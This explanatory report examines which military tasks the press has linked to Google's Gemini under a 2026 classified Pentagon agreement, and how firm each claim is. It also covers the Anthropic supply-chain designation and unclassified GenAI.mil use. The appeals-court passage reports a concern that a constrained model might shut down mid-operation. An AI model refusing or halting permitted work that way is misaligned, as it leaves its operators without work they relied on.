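# Reported military uses of Google's Gemini under the classified Pentagon agreement

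## What did Google agree to provide, and to whom?

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user gives them. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, make plans and write computer code. Gemini also reads images, audio and video. On 27 April 2026 Google and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) amended an existing contract so that the department could run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose. (Since 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, the name its own documents now use.) News organisations linked the deal to intelligence analysis, mission planning and work on military targets. Most of the controversy concerns the work on targets, because it can lead to strikes that kill people.

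### Networks and APIs

A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, with no link to the public internet. The Pentagon grades these networks by "impact level". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, while Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. An analyst on one of these networks cannot use the public version of Gemini there, and may not take a secret report off the network to use it elsewhere. For Gemini to process secret material, a copy of the model has to run on computers inside the network, which the amendment made possible.

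Google sells the department "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", according to a company spokesperson quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive the results. For example, a military programmer who maintains a database of intelligence reports could write a short piece of code that sends each report to Gemini, with an instruction to list every vehicle in the text and the time and place, and stores the reply in a table. Nobody has to type into a chat window, and the analyst who reads the table may see Gemini's output only as another column in familiar software. Another programmer can send satellite photographs or a draft plan the same way.

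Google says it is supplying the models it sells to businesses, and little in those models fixes their military use in advance. By contrast, the maker of a missile's guidance camera builds it to a specification for one function, and the buyer tests it for that function. With Gemini, the Pentagon and its contractors decide the use when they write the software that calls the model, and they can change it by editing a few lines. Even a complete description of the product therefore can't establish what the military does with it. That requires knowing which software the Pentagon has connected to Gemini.

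### From Project Maven to the 2026 amendment

Google had earlier worked on Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, at first mainly to pick out objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract, which was worth around $9 million. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. Its Maven Smart System, which merges military data and speeds up the choice and processing of targets, is now the programme's best-known product. Google also published AI principles in 2018 that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the list but kept more general commitments to human oversight and international law.

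On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes several steps towards a goal and operates other software along the way. Each contract was capped at $200 million, but the cap does not show how much Google earned. The same announcement listed the Maven Smart System among the platforms through which the office was already giving staff access to generative AI models, though it did not link any of the four companies to that platform. The idea of putting a language model inside targeting software had therefore been around for nearly a year, if not longer, when Google signed its amendment.

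Gemini's first large role was in unclassified work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, which included Gemini. Gemini agents followed in March 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Brandi Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026) dates the announcement of xAI's and OpenAI's models to 31 August, more than eight months after Gemini became available on the portal.

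On the classified side the order was reversed, with Google last of the four companies that had won awards in 2025. Anthropic's Claude was already running there, and OpenAI and xAI had agreed their own terms while the Pentagon was falling out with Anthropic. On 16 April 2026, The Information reported that Google was negotiating to put Gemini into classified settings, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. One of them said that the terms under discussion would allow all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed extra wording against use in domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons (including targeting) without "appropriate" human oversight and control.

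On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking the company to refuse all classified work. They wrote that on a secret network, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

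The news broke the next day. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg, and an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed to the Washington Examiner that it contains the "lawful use" language. Google's spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its contract, presumably the July 2025 award or a successor to it, and that the change included API access. The fuller wording, "any lawful government purpose", came from The Information's reporting. The public knows the detailed terms, including one that denies Google a veto over lawful operations, mainly from the press.

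On 1 May the Pentagon issued a release titled "Classified Networks AI Agreements", which covers eight companies. Some accounts say seven because the morning version named only Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February. A few hours later the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer announced that Oracle had joined, and Oracle (2026) put out its own statement the same day. The release on the War Department's website now names all eight.

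Some of the companies make models, while others mainly supply cloud computing or the chips that models run on. The department said in its release that the agreements cover both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, for "lawful operational use". It gave no prices and no dates for when any model would become available. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still finalising details. Google had signed four days earlier, so it was presumably already on contract. The April and May announcements establish only that the Pentagon is allowed to run Gemini on secret and more highly classified networks, not that anyone there had yet used it for a particular task.

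### Why the Pentagon wanted more suppliers

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026, Claude was part of the Maven toolkit on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop both limits and allow any lawful use.

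The two sides did not openly disagree about the uses themselves. Department officials said they wanted to do neither, but they refused to give a private company the final say over how the military uses a tool it has bought. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons to be safe, and it objected to surveillance on the grounds of fundamental rights.

After negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, on 27 February and 3 March 2026, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts on the grounds that its products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. No American company had received one before, according to *Anthropic Supply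 Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

This left the Pentagon trying to remove a model on which some of its classified work depended. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said on television on 1 May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that Anthropic had not wanted to work with the department on the department's terms. He said his office had therefore sought several providers, including infrastructure companies and makers of both open-source and proprietary models. Michael was defending a decision his own side had made, so his account of Anthropic's conduct deserves some caution. His point about dependence holds whoever was at fault, because a customer with only one supplier has a problem whether the supplier leaves or the customer drops it.

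The replacement took months. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete, and the department has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. The May release does not match any company to any task, so it does not show whether Gemini took over any of Claude's tasks.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down the designation under one of the laws and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the administrative record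 behind the measures "slim".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation and cause the operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

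On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts for now, but the wider ban does not stand.

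When Google negotiated in April, suppliers could already see from this example what might happen if they insisted on binding limits. On 8 April, a little over a week before the first report of Google's talks, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case ran. Only Google's executives could confirm whether this influenced their decision.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

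People arguing over such deals often confuse decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that provides information or recommendations while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In decision support, a model might read several hundred intelligence reports and draft a list of ten buildings, with reasons for thinking each is a command post. An officer rejects four and sends the other six to legal review and then to a commander, who orders a strike on two. The model's draft shapes everything that follows, but people still decide which buildings to strike. A drone is an autonomous weapon if a crew launches it to patrol an area for an hour and it attacks when its software matches what the camera sees to a stored description of a vehicle. The crew chooses the area and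 the type of vehicle, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle that the drone hits.

The same model could in principle serve in either arrangement. Gemini returns text or other data to the program that called it, and the classification depends on what that program does next and whether a person makes a decision between the output and the attack. Because the definition of decision support requires only that a person "formally" decide, it covers both an officer who spends an hour on each building and one who approves all ten in two minutes.

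Google's public position is that AI should not be used in "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Read literally, that does not rule out using AI to draft the list of buildings, because an officer and a commander still make the choice.

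## Which tasks did the press report for Gemini, and how firm is each report?

Journalists covering the April amendment linked Gemini to intelligence analysis, mission planning, targeting support and target identification. Intelligence analysts use reports, images and intercepted messages to try to establish what an adversary has and is doing. Mission planners work out the routes, timing and forces for an operation. Targeting support is any work that contributes to the steps leading to a strike, such as summarising the intelligence on a building. Target identification is the narrower task of judging that a particular object or person is a possible military target.

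No official has publicly confirmed that Gemini does any of these tasks on a classified network. Reporters established that the Pentagon is allowed to use it there. The specific tasks mostly came from background sentences, general remarks about military AI, and a report on another company's model.

### What the April reports established

The Information broke the news of the signed deal on 28 April, citing one person familiar with the matter. Twelve days earlier, Woo's *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties* had described negotiations over a general permission for all lawful uses. The details that other outlets took from the 28 April story were similarly general and mentioned a military task only once. The signed text kept Google's proposed wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which named "target selection", meaning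 the choice of which identified targets to attack. This restriction is not evidence that anyone planned to use Gemini for target selection, though the negotiators evidently thought the possibility worth covering.

Reuters relayed The Information's report the same day, in a story that The Jerusalem Post republished, but said it "could not verify the report". Bloomberg soon got confirmation from a Pentagon official, but cautioned that many details of the deal remained unclear. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a source who confirmed the phrase "all lawful use", and it concluded that Gemini "can now be used" in classified settings.

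The New York Times seems to have had several sources. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, a short digest that appears to summarise the Times' story, attributes the phrase "any lawful governmental purpose" to "people with knowledge of the deal". The Information's wording was "government purpose". This small difference may mean that the Times heard the phrase independently, but the digest's writer could also have introduced it.

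The headline of Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story, "Google Clears Pentagon to Use AI Tools in Classified Settings", is again about permission. The story has circulated largely through second-hand accounts. According to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, the Journal reported that the agreement includes a statement that Google does not intend its systems for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That roughly matches the clause in The Information's report.

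All this makes the reports of permission very firm, and the Pentagon's own release of 1 May removed any doubt that Google had signed. Martin (2026), in the German broadcaster DW's article *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, described the agreements as enabling Google, OpenAI and SpaceX to bring their models onto classified networks. A picture caption in the article included the further prediction that ChatGPT and other platforms would replace Claude there. But the number of outlets doesn't strengthen the evidence for any particular task, because the anonymous sources whose claims spread most widely were describing a contract. However many people confirm that the Pentagon may run Gemini on a secret network, their confirmation doesn't show what the Pentagon uses it for.

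### How a sentence about networks became a claim about Gemini

Mission planning and weapons targeting entered the coverage largely through one background sentence in the Reuters story, which said that classified networks handle "a wide range of sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting". That sentence describes the networks in general, and it would be true even if the Pentagon used Gemini on them only for routine office work.

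Other publications then incorporated this line into their descriptions of the deal. CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026) attributed the news to The Information and wrote that the lawful uses open to the Pentagon include "applications on classified networks that support sensitive operations", giving mission planning and weapons targeting as examples. The words "that support" can describe either the networks or the applications. If they describe the applications, the article attributes to The Information a report that Gemini applications would support weapons targeting, which is a much stronger claim than Reuters made. On 29 April, eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) linked Gemini's new access to the same two tasks.

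CDO Magazine's version is defensible as a description of the contract, which allows any lawful purpose. That presumably includes helping with lawful targeting, within whatever limits the oversight clause imposes. But the sentence is not a report that anyone in the Pentagon is using Gemini for targeting or has decided to.

ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, wrote that how the Pentagon might employ Gemini "isn't clear". The same sentence listed things the military already does with AI: analysing drone footage, eliminating pay discrepancies, analysing intelligence and providing targeting support. The inclusion of pay discrepancies shows that the list covers the whole department and all its software, but a hurried reader could take it as a list of Gemini's tasks. The article also mentions "mission planning", in a forecast by John Carberry of the cybersecurity company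 Xcape about what military versions of AI models will prioritise. Carberry was giving an opinion as an outside commentator and did not claim to know the Pentagon's plans.

Repeating Reuters' sentence in more articles does not strengthen it, but there is a better argument for the same conclusion. The Pentagon wanted models on its classified networks without task-by-task limits, it had already used Claude there, and staff on those networks plan missions and prepare targets. It would be a little surprising if nobody had tried Gemini on such work. This is a reasonable guess about a customer's behaviour and should be presented as one.

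### Where "target identification" came from

The Journal's report about target identification concerned Anthropic's language model, not Gemini. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban on the company. Google did not sign its amendment until late April.

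Only the March report can be traced, and it supports a claim about Claude. Second-hand accounts of Ramkumar's April article don't show whether it also used the phrase, or about which model. A reader could easily merge the two stories, since the same newspaper covered both within about two months and both concerned commercial AI on secret military systems.

The March report is indirectly relevant to Gemini. If Central Command used a language model to identify targets in March, then the Pentagon is willing to give such models that task, and it was looking for replacements for the model that did it. But OpenAI and xAI were also offering replacements, and OpenAI reportedly finalised its deal on 27 February, two months before Google. Nothing in the March report suggests that the task would have passed to Gemini rather than to one of their models.

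### What named officials have said

Of the four tasks, intelligence analysis has the best support from people speaking on the record, though none of them was describing a classified deployment of Gemini. At the launch of GenAI.mil, Hegseth said in a video that the software, which is built on Gemini, would help the military quickly analyse video and imagery, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported. Here a senior official described something close to intelligence analysis, but he was promoting an unclassified portal and talking about the future. Plenty of military video also has nothing to do with intelligence, such as a maintenance crew's footage of a damaged engine.

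The Intercept obtained the July 2025 contracts through a lawsuit and found that all four, including Google's, also mention refining models for "areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". This is an official statement of purpose that covers Gemini, but it is boilerplate shared by four companies' contracts for prototype work, so it does not show what Google went on to build.

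Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke about Gemini twice in March 2026. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Michael said Google's agents would begin on unclassified networks, which have the most users, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". Talks with Google about classified networks were already under way. According to the article, the agents were meant to automate routine jobs across a workforce of about three million.

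So seven weeks before the signing, a named official envisioned using Gemini on secret networks for an extension of office work. People who handle secrets also write briefings, fill in forms and search long documents, and they have to do this on a classified network if the material is classified. "Classified use" therefore covers much more than targeting, and a good deal of it may be routine.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Michael also compared the models at a defence conference. Michael considered Claude particularly good at coding and xAI's model good with "real-time content", and said Gemini benefited from Google's control of YouTube, presumably because it gives Google an enormous stock of video from which its models can learn. That would help with drone footage, but Michael did not name drone footage or any other task for Gemini.

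#### Stanley's interview in April

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, spoke to CNBC about Google in late April. Publications that summarised the interview differ on what Stanley confirmed. TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’* reported that Stanley confirmed the department had secured the use of Gemini, and quoted the remark that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing". But TechRadar attributed the claim that Gemini would be used on classified projects to an unnamed source cited by CNBC. In its headline, TechRadar combined the two claims and reported that the Pentagon had confirmed the classified use.

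Particle.news' *Google Strikes Pentagon Deal To Run Gemini on Classified Networks*, an automated-looking digest of several outlets' coverage, went further and credited Stanley personally with confirming expanded use of Google's models for classified work. The body of TechRadar's article is probably the better guide, because people who condense a story are more likely to merge two sources than to invent a second one. The discrepancy matters little now, since the department put its agreement with Google on the record a few days later. But Stanley does not describe a classified task in any of these accounts, so citing Stanley for one would go beyond the reporting.

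Stanley also said that the tools were saving thousands of work hours each week. Those hours are very unlikely to have been saved on classified work, though Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) could give that impression by linking the remark to Gemini in an article about the classified deal. Google and the Pentagon had signed the amendment only on the afternoon of 27 April, and Stanley was describing a weekly saving that staff were already making. By then Gemini had been on the unclassified portal for more than four months. Adding to the confusion, the department announced two newer models for that portal, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, on the day of the signing, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026).

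The reported saving of 10,000 hours a week is also small if it covers everyone on GenAI.mil. Stanley told Congress in mid-May that the platform had more than 1.2 million users, so each would save about 30 seconds a week. Stanley may have meant only a few teams, or may have been speaking loosely. Either way, the figure is a claim about convenience, and nobody has published the measurements behind it.

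#### Google's own list

A Google spokesperson told CNBC that the company supports government agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects" in areas like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner carried the same statement.

This is the most concrete list that anyone has given on the record, and it includes none of the four tasks. But the statement is loose. It covers all government agencies, so the diplomatic translation may be for the State Department. It covers Google's "expertise" in general, so some of the projects may not use Gemini. It does not separate classified projects from unclassified ones, and the word "like" leaves the list open. Google was also facing a staff protest and had every reason to choose its most harmless examples, so the absence of intelligence and targeting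 from the list is weak evidence that the work excludes them.

### How firm the evidence is for each task

The table grades the public evidence that the Pentagon uses Gemini for each task on classified networks. "Officially confirmed" means a named official or an official document supports the claim, "anonymously sourced" means a news organisation relied on unnamed people for it, and "inferred" means someone concluded it from a statement about something else.

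| Task | Source | Basis | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Bloomberg Government; The Intercept | Hegseth on video and imagery at the launch of the unclassified portal; a shared list of areas in the 2025 contracts | Officially confirmed as an aim; inferred as a classified use |
| Mission planning | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post; CDO Magazine | A background sentence about what classified networks handle, later attached to Google's AI | Inferred |
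| Targeting support | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post; ClearanceJobs | The same sentence, and a list of what the military does with AI in general | Inferred |
| Target identification | The Wall Street Journal in March, as relayed by The Intercept | A report about Anthropic's model in Iran | Inferred, from another company's model |

No row is graded "anonymously sourced". Unnamed people supplied much of the April coverage, but they revealed only the deal's existence and wording.

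### What has come out since April

Any claim that Gemini was doing classified work in the first days after 27 April deserves some suspicion, because signing an agreement doesn't immediately give analysts access to a model. In May, Michael described the difficulty of moving to new suppliers after relying on Anthropic alone. Defense One (2026) quoted him as saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that the department couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily".

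On 14 May, Stanley (2026) submitted *Written Statement for the Record*, about the department's use of AI, to a House subcommittee. Stanley credited the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and cutting some targeting work from days to seconds. The operation had begun in February, well before Google's amendment. Stanley did not mention Google or Gemini.

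The most informative remarks came in September, when Michael told reporters at a conference that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. Michael added that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and had found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

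Michael mentioned Gemini only in a hypothetical, arguing that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have been Gemini "or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier". The remark may reflect a low opinion of Gemini, but Michael was making a point about dependence and needed to name a model the Pentagon had not depended on. The praise for ChatGPT and Grok also deserves some skepticism, since Michael was defending the decision to drop Claude and the department was fighting Anthropic in court.

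Timing may explain why these remarks don't mention Gemini. OpenAI had a classified agreement about two months before Google did. If Palantir's engineers began replacing Claude in the spring, as "months ago" suggests, they would naturally have started with models whose makers had already signed. Gemini could have arrived later, or be running in other classified software. Vincent noted that suppliers and deployment methods differ between workspaces, so whether a model is used in one is a poor guide to whether it is used in the others.

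The Intercept sued for documents that might have shown which tasks Gemini was used for. It obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies, including one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment. When it published its account, the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for Google and the others. Google's documents may not name the tasks even once they are released, because the government blacked out its descriptions of the items it had added to the contracts as the work expanded, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

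Two researchers left Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that their departures had intensified scrutiny of Google's part in the classified agreements. The official record it cited was still the 1 May announcement, by then almost six months old.

### What remains unconfirmed

Nobody has confirmed whether staff have used Gemini for real work on any classified network, which software they used if they did, or whether Gemini runs inside Maven. There is no public evidence that Gemini's output has contributed to a strike, and no official denial that it has.

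The absence of Gemini from Stanley's testimony is almost no evidence that the military wasn't using it, because Stanley did not name any company that makes language models. The testimony also left out Anthropic's Claude, even though Claude had been part of Maven's toolkit.

Michael's remarks in September are slightly stronger evidence that Gemini was not in use in Maven, because Michael named two other models but not Gemini. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Gemini was in use. Suppose also that, if it was, there was a 50 per cent chance that Michael would mention only the other two. If it was not, Michael would certainly not have listed it among the models that users had tried. The remarks should then lower this person's estimate to about 33 per cent. If the chance of leaving Gemini out was 80 per cent, because Michael was just giving a couple of examples,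 the estimate falls only to about 44 per cent. These inputs are made up, but the estimate stays well above zero for any plausible choice of them.

Google itself may not know which tasks the Pentagon gives Gemini. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued to ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the Pentagon deploys its model on a classified network. Krell was commenting as an outsider, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is real. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

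## What has Gemini been used for on unclassified networks?

The Pentagon has been far more open about Gemini's use on unclassified networks than on classified ones. Since December 2025, its staff have used Gemini through GenAI.mil, a government website where they type requests and upload files much as they would with a commercial chatbot. They use it mainly for paperwork, such as drafting and summarising documents, searching policy and preparing for meetings.

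### What the portal offers

The department opened GenAI.mil to all its military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. They may enter controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files, which isn't secret but which the government still restricts. The portal is cleared for Impact Level 5, one step below the secret networks, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025).

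At the launch, Google Cloud (2025) suggested using Gemini to summarise policy handbooks, draw up compliance checklists and extract key terms from descriptions of contract work. It also suggested using it for "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". This is closer to military operations than the other uses, though an unclassified plan might only concern an exercise or a shipment of equipment.

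Gemini on the portal uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. It also draws on Google Search. The department said that this makes the answers reliable and greatly reduces hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Retrieval helps, but a model can still misread the right passage or rely on an outdated one. Some service members worried that stored search results could contaminate the answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The tool displays a reminder to double-check everything, according to a Joint Base San Antonio article for staff.

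GAMECHANGER, one of the department's main reference tools, was a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO (2026) announced that it would shut the application down on 26 June and offer the same searches through GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Users got only a trial version that day, with the full version due later in the summer.

### Assistants for repeated tasks

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build their own assistants without writing code. For example, a supervisor who nominates people for awards every few months can describe the required format in ordinary English, add the relevant rules and save the result as an assistant. After that, the supervisor only has to enter notes on someone's year and correct the draft. Colleagues can use the same assistant.

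In *Gemini for Government*, Google's Jim Kelly (2026) gave award submissions, action items from team calls and "read-aheads" (papers sent out before a meeting) as examples of uses for the tool. Google also supplied eight ready-made agents. They can summarise meeting notes, build budgets and check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

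The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* described uses that were slightly more military. It said operators could generate after-action reports, which record what happened in an exercise or mission, and analysts could turn restricted images into memos. These were suggestions for a new product, so they don't show how often anyone does either.

Staff built agents quickly, though officials' counts are hard to reconcile. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering office, said on 23 April that the total was 100,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Three weeks later Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed more than 60,000. In late June the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Some of these figures may include every agent staff created, and others only those they used. Since building an agent can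 take a few minutes, none of the totals is a good measure of the work done.

### How many people use it?

The most widely repeated figures for GenAI.mil's growth, 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, both appear to be wrong. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported them in this form.

The numbers come from a talk that Emil Michael gave on 12 June. In the transcript, published with Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Michael said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December because people didn't know where to go and the rules were unclear. He said the department "just blew through that" and launched Gemini. The 80,000 seems to refer to people who used AI at work before the GenAI.mil portal existed. In Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage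 soars* (2026), a Google executive said that GenAI.mil gained 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. About two thirds of the growth to 1.5 million therefore came in the first month, and the next half-million took another five months.

Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", but that figure is almost certainly a total, and the number of daily users in June was probably much lower. Two weeks later, the CDAO said that just over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal, which counts everyone who had ever tried it. If Michael was right, more than nine in ten of them used it daily. The CDAO also said that users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in about six months. Even 99 million prompts would be only 62 per person, or roughly one every three days.

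A better measure of regular use came in September, when Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. It was higher than the total of 1.7 million that Stanley had given at the start of July. By then, the portal also offered ChatGPT and Grok, which had both joined on 31 August. Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, had reported that ChatGPT would arrive about two months earlier. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, wrote that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion". The September figure doesn't show how many people still choose Gemini.

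The growth also reflects pressure from leadership. At the launch, Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in". Glassman said staff were "pressurized to use it" and leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal. The department had also lost many people through a resignation programme, and Glassman presented AI partly as a way to cope. The high user count is therefore weaker evidence that people find the tool useful than it would be if they had paid for it themselves.

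### Who measured the hours saved?

Apparently nobody outside the department has documented its use of Gemini, and apart from Stanley's unexplained weekly total, the department has mostly offered anecdotes. The best known is about reports that Congress requires from the department. Michael said that an employee could load the relevant papers into Gemini and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. In the transcript, he says this in the voice of an imagined employee and doesn't name a report or an office. It sounds like an illustration, although news coverage has treated it as an actual result.

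Glassman described a real case in which an understaffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, though he didn't identify the report. About a week later, the team told him it was the best they had produced in five years. But the team was judging its own work, and Glassman was the senior official who had told them to use the tool. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, concluded that the quality of such work remained unproven.

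Rogelberg cited figures from congressional auditors showing that the number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If the time spent on each report fell from 200 hours to five, the department would save about 273,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 130 full-time employees. That would be welcome, but small for a workforce of 3.5 million. Congress also relies on these reports to oversee the department, so a serious error that nobody notices in a draft could easily do more harm than the time saved is worth.

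The department gave Nextgov/FCW two more examples. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build a personnel database in three months instead of several years, saving an estimated ten weeks of labour annually. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used it to cut the time needed to draft contract descriptions "from weeks to hours". Both examples are plausible, since language models are good at writing code and routine prose, but the department chose them, and "several years" is a guess at how long the database would have taken without Gemini.

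Measuring the time savings properly would have been fairly simple. The Pentagon could have given the tool to some offices a few months before others, then compared how long similar tasks took, including time spent checking and correcting drafts. It gave up the easiest comparison by opening the portal to everyone on the same day. Glassman told DefenseScoop not to expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, likening the problem to measuring the time people saved by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. That is fair for the department as a whole, but it doesn't explain why nobody could time a few hundred contract descriptions.

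### The view from users

In September, Vincent reported comments from two anonymous officials with access to GenAI.mil. One was enthusiastic. The other, who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, said 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil," this official said, adding that users couldn't build agents or have the tool inside an email inbox.

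The comparison is one person's estimate and deserves no more trust than Michael's figure of 200 hours. The remark about agents is harder to understand, because staff had been building agents for six months by then. Members of the department's GenAI.mil task force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build them in July, according to the photo caption in Vincent's article.

The official most likely meant something more capable by "agent". 9to5Google compared Agent Designer to Gems, the customised versions of Gemini that Google offers consumers. Such an assistant can follow saved instructions and work through documents, but the user has to open the portal and supply the material. A commercial agent with access to a mailbox can find the relevant messages, take a figure from an attached spreadsheet and draft the reply. Along with the agents, the official complained about the API and the inbox, which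 are both ways of connecting a model to other software. Without them, people have to copy text in and out by hand, which might account for much of the four hours.

Another possibility is that the official did not have Gemini in mind. Vincent presented the comments as reactions to the newly added models, and OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT's features on the portal in stages. Or the official may not have known about Agent Designer. By June only about 50,000 people, around 3 per cent of the portal's users, had signed up for training, which Michael described as an hour-long session with Google.

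Google's April amendment includes API access, so programmers on classified networks may be able to make the connections that this official lacked. Gemini could then become more deeply embedded in classified work than in the office work the public knows about.

### How office work could affect a strike

When an interviewer asked about the risks of GenAI.mil, Michael said it was for "the average employee", not the warfighters in Central Command. But the portal's task force has been streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Combat units have plenty of ordinary paperwork, so this isn't evidence that they use Gemini in combat.

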